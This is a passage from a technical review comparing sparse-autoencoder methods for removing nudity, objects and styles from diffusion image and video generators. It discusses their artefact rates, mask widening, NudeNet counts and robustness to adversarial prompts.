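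The list of faults might favour PER, because it describes typical results of strong suppression and requires the judge to accept pictures that are "abstract, noisy, or heavily stylized" as long as their style is consistent, so a jumble of misplaced patches could pass. Two studies with human annotators largely remove this worry.

Eighteen people judged 150 pictures. By majority vote, they found artefacts in 90.7 percent of SAEmnesia's pictures, 10 percent of PER's and none of the unmodified model's. The vision-language model found them in 39.5, 14 and 10 percent respectively, so it missed more than half of the damage that people saw after SAEmnesia's suppression.

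In the other, 26 people compared SAEmnesia's pictures with PER's in 47 pairs:

| Judgement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PER better | 885 | 74.8% |
| SAEmnesia better | 42 | 3.6% |
| Both bad | 231 | 19.5% |
| Both good | 25 | 2.1% |

Excluding ties, the annotators preferred PER 95.5 percent of the time. Cassano and colleagues give a confidence interval of 93.9 to 96.6 percent, which is probably too narrow if it treats the judgements as independent, since they come from the same few people and pairs of pictures. The preference is still clear, but the annotators considered both pictures bad in about a fifth of all judgements.

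The improvement also varies greatly between objects. With SAeUron's features, the artefact rate fell from 98.0 to 3.9 percent for birds and from 74.5 to 5.9 percent for bears. For dogs, it fell only from 56.9 to 52.9 percent, and for humans it stayed at 31.4 percent. Cassano and colleagues attribute similar differences in SAEmnesia's results to how well the SAE detects each object. The result for humans suggests that the method may work poorly for removing nudity, which always involves a human body.

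### How wide the mask has to be

The mask follows the object closely in the sample pictures, but replacement often fails to remove the object unless the mask is widened. The table compares suppression with replacement at different mask widths. UA measures removal, IRA measures how well other objects are preserved, and CRA does the same for styles.

| System | Edit | UA | IRA | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
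| SAeUron | Suppression | 87.16 | 85.57 | 74.14 |
| SAeUron | Replacement, not widened | 49.12 | 95.57 | 97.95 |
| SAeUron | Replacement, one patch wider | 85.37 | 81.14 | 86.55 |
| SAEmnesia | Suppression | 94.65 | 91.39 | 88.48 |
| SAEmnesia | Replacement, not widened | 77.84 | 95.73 | 99.28 |
| SAEmnesia | Replacement, one patch wider | 91.37 | 91.92 | 97.97 |
| G-SAE | Suppression | 78.14 | 96.14 | 95.56 |
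| G-SAE | Replacement, not widened | 93.33 | 95.39 | 96.95 |
| G-SAE | Replacement, one patch wider | 94.02 | 96.11 | 95.87 |

With SAeUron's features, widening the mask by one patch raised removal from 49.12 to 85.37 percent but lowered retention of other objects from 95.57 to 81.14 percent. Widening enlarges false detections as well as correct ones, so if a feature is wrongly active on one patch of a harmless picture, PER can replace up to nine patches instead of one.

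SAeUron depends on widening the mask much more than the systems trained with labels do. Many of its features respond to parts of an object, such as a rabbit's ears, so the original mask may cover the ears and miss the body. G-SAE hardly needs widening, and with PER it reached the highest average of any method in the paper, 95.33 percent, compared with 94.28 percent for SalUn.

The gains are mainly in style. PER raised CRA by 12 points for SAeUron and 9 for SAEmnesia, but it lowered SAeUron's IRA by 4 points. PER can't solve the problem of shared features, because it relies on the same features. When someone removes cats, the feature that responds to the heads of both cats and dogs would also mark a dog's head, and PER would replace the head instead of distorting it. Kim, Jung and colleagues, who developed SAEParate, treat choosing the edit and training the SAE as separate problems. An SAE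 that distinguishes similar concepts better could give PER a better mask, but neither paper tests SAEParate's features with PER.

On SDXL Turbo, PER cut the artefact rate from 61 to 8 percent. This was of little use, because the classifier still recognised the object PER was meant to remove in about 86 percent of the pictures, as it did with suppression.

### Nudity

For nudity, Cassano and colleagues applied PER to the existing SAEs for Stable Diffusion 1.4. These are the NudeNet counts on I2P:

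| Features from | Edit | Breasts, genitalia and buttocks | Feet, bellies and armpits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | Suppression | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| SAeUron | Replacement | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| SAEmnesia, one feature | Suppression | 18 | 29 | 47 |
| SAEmnesia, one feature | Replacement | 7 | 20 | 27 |
| SAEmnesia, two features | Suppression | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| SAEmnesia, two features | Replacement | 3 | 4 | 7 |

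PER clearly improved results with SAEmnesia's single feature, but the total number of detections rose slightly with SAeUron's features. Detections of female breasts rose from four to nine in the SAeUron case, though counts this small may partly reflect chance.

With SAEmnesia's single feature, 18 of the 27 remaining NudeNet detections are bellies and armpits, which also appear in many harmless pictures. If these belong to swimmers or people in sleeveless clothes, PER correctly left them in place, but they still count against it in the NudeNet total.

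Suppressing SAEmnesia's single feature produced artefacts in 98 percent of the edited pictures. NudeNet can't detect a body in a picture that has become a grey blob, so the fall from 743 detections to 47 must partly reflect ruined pictures. PER lowered the count further, to 27, and produced fewer artefacts, though it still visibly damaged 39.7 percent of the pictures.

Yet the FID reported for SAEmnesia is 14.72, close to the unmodified model's 14.04. FID is measured on pictures generated from everyday captions, which seldom activate the nudity feature, while the artefact rate is measured on pictures from the nudity test. A method can therefore ruin nearly every picture it is meant to edit and still have an FID close to the unmodified model's.

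The paper doesn't specify whether the 98 percent covers all I2P prompts. If it does, most of the damaged pictures contained no nudity to begin with, because the unmodified model's 743 detections can come from at most 16 percent of its 4,703 pictures. PER's effect on everyday pictures is also uncertain. In the table, each PER version has exactly the same FID and CLIP scores as the suppression it replaces, which suggests the scores were copied, not measured again.

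### Adversarial prompts

PER doesn't make the systems more resistant to attack. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, SAeUron's UA for objects fell to 28.3 percent with PER and 34.2 percent with suppression. SAEmnesia's fell from 91.1 to 56.2 percent with PER and from 97.6 to 57.5 percent with suppression.

In the SAEmnesia result, suppression still did slightly better than PER after the attack. PER's score dropped less, by 34.9 points compared with 40.1, but only because it started lower. Cassano and colleagues count the result in PER's favour because of this smaller drop. The classifier's forced choice of a label may have lowered all these figures.

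In principle, an adversarial prompt could evade the detector by producing the object while keeping the selected features below their thresholds. PER would then change nothing. Suppression has the same weakness because it uses the same thresholds.

### A single feature that recognises nudity

*D-Scope*, from September 2026, provides stronger evidence for detection. It searched for a single SAE feature that indicates whether a picture contains nudity, using an SAE with 18,432 features and SANA-Sprint, a diffusion transformer that can generate a picture in one step.

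The developers wrote pairs of nude and non-nude prompts for 40 scenes and kept 20 of the scenes for the test. They added 40 deliberately difficult test pictures, generated from prompts for swimwear, sports clothing, bare limbs and close-ups of faces. People labelled each picture by what it actually showed. To score a feature on a picture, the developers averaged its 16 strongest activations among the picture's 1,024 positions. They chose the feature whose score best separated nude from non-nude pictures in the 20 scenes outside the test.

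On the 118 test pictures, the chosen feature reached an AUROC of 0.980, meaning that a randomly chosen nude picture had a 98% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen non-nude one. Guessing would give 50%. The result hardly changed when averaging over anywhere from four positions to all 1,024.

The paper gives no separate figure for the difficult pictures, but we can work out a lower limit. The test has 35 nude and 83 non-nude pictures, which make 2,905 pairs, and the feature ranks about 58 of them wrongly. Even if all 58 errors involved the 40 difficult pictures, the AUROC on those would be

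$$1-\frac{58}{35\times 40} \approx 0.96$$

An SAE feature can therefore distinguish nudity from swimwear and bare limbs, at least in this small set. None of the papers on removal tested this distinction directly.

The test doesn't cover implicit prompts, however. The nude pictures came from versions of the prompts that specified nudity, so the feature could be responding partly to the wording. Maps of its activation are evidence that it doesn't respond to wording alone, since they show which parts of the picture activate it. The developers also set no threshold for classifying a picture as nude, so there is no false-alarm rate. They describe the experiment as a demonstration rather than a validated moderation system.

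They didn't try to remove nudity with this feature, but they did try to remove artistic styles by suppressing one feature per style. Among settings that kept at least 90 percent of other styles and objects recognisable, the best removed the target style from 53.8 percent of pictures on SANA-Sprint and 44 percent on another model, Nitro-1-PixArt. On SANA-Sprint, suppression removed the mosaic style from every picture and the neon-lines style from only 2.5 percent. Because the detection result is for nudity and the removal results are for styles, the gap between 0.980 and these figures doesn't measure how much harder editing is than detection.

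*D-Scope* offers a plausible reason for a gap between detection and editing. An SAE's encoder determines which patches activate a feature, but an edit uses the feature's decoder direction, and its effect depends on how later layers respond to that direction. A feature can therefore be active on exactly the right patches and still have a weak or widespread effect when someone changes its strength.

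Other results in the same paper suggest that "poor controls" is too broad. The developers made local changes, such as turning a dress red, by adding one feature's direction inside a mask around the object. They limited the change to between 0.05 and 1.5 times the typical length of an activation vector, whereas the earlier example of suppression moved the vector by about three times its length. With the best SAEs, this achieved 78 to 86 percent of the improvement from a direction computed with the desired picture's own activations. They chose the best strength for each picture afterwards, which inflates the result, and adding a colour may be easier than removing an object. Still, part of the trouble with SAeUron and SAEmnesia probably comes from the size of their edits rather than the features themselves.

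### Confining removal to a region of a video

*EraseSAE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses SAE features to locate a concept, but fills the region differently. It works on video generators, where changing one frame can cause flicker in the next, so it needs to leave as much of the video untouched as possible.

EraseSAE's autoencoder has two parts, one for the general scene and one for the concepts to remove. During training, the diffusion model's own attention to the concept's words marks the relevant region, so the training data depends on prompts that name the concept. To choose features, the system compares each feature's average activation on the target, $\mu_c$, with its highest average on the background or any other concept, $\mu_{\mathrm{base}}$:

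$$S = \mu_c \cdot \max\left(0,\ \log\frac{\mu_c}{\mu_{\mathrm{base}}}\right)$$

This formula leaves out a tiny constant in the fraction and a filter that discards features active in too few examples. Comparing with the strongest competitor lowers the score of features shared between concepts. In the earlier example, SAeUron's rule gave the highest score to a feature that averages 4 on cats, 4 on dogs and 0 on everything else, but here that feature scores $4\log 1=0$. A feature that averages 4 on cats and has a next-highest average of 1 scores $4\log 4\approx 5.5$. The score only penalises overlap with concepts included in the comparison, and the paper doesn't name the ones it compared with nudity.

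During generation, the selected features produce a new mask $M_t$ at each timestep within a chosen interval. The model makes one noise prediction for the user's prompt, $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_{\mathrm{user}}$, and one for a safe alternative, $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_{\mathrm{safe}}$. The system combines them as follows:

$$\hat{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}} = \boldsymbol{\epsilon}_{\mathrm{user}} - s\,(\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_{\mathrm{user}}-\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_{\mathrm{safe}})\odot M_t$$

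The prediction changes only inside the mask, where a strength of $s=1$ gives exactly the safe prediction and a higher value pushes it further away from the user's prompt. This method can replace a nude figure with a clothed one, whereas PER fills the gap with whatever else is in the picture.

On 100 test prompts, EraseSAE reduced the share of nudity detected from 68.13 to 7.13 percent on HunyuanVideo and from 28.25 to 2.62 percent on CogVideoX. The strongest competitor, T2VUnlearning, left 10.89 and 2.88 percent. EraseSAE also changed the videos less. On a scale where 100 means identical, structural similarity to the original videos was 65.69 and 74.99 with EraseSAE, compared with 60.67 and 42.39 with T2VUnlearning.

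The most relevant experiment compares ways of using the features on HunyuanVideo:

| Edit | Nudity rate | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.13 | – |
| Subtract the selected features | 51.30 | 62.31 |
| Set all activations in the mask to zero | 6.56 | 53.51 |
| Guide the masked region towards the safe prompt | 7.13 | 65.69 |

Subtraction removed little nudity and still changed the videos more than masked guidance did. This supports using sparse features to detect but not to edit, in a different kind of model and with a different replacement. But Wang, Li and colleagues report only one result for subtraction, and a stronger version might have removed more. The two masked edits removed about the same amount of nudity but differed by 12 points in similarity, so the mask accounts for most of the removal and the replacement determines how much of the video is preserved.

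The mask doesn't require the special autoencoder either. With an ordinary SAE, the nudity rate was 12.76 percent and the similarity 56.97. These results are clearly worse, but the nudity rate is still far below the 51.30 percent from subtraction with the special autoencoder.

The extra prediction can slow generation considerably. On HunyuanVideo, EraseSAE nearly doubled the time per frame, from 3.55 to 6.97 seconds, which is about as long as ordinary negative prompting takes. On CogVideoX, it added only 0.05 seconds to the original 3.61 seconds per frame.

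Wang, Li and colleagues also tested still images from FLUX.1 on I2P, where the count of exposed body parts fell from 605 to 160. This was the lowest total in their comparison, below UCE's 173. But detections specific to men fell only from 38 to 27, while UCE reduced them to 12. The paper reports no artefact rate, and its similarity scores don't show whether the mask leaves swimmers or statues unchanged.
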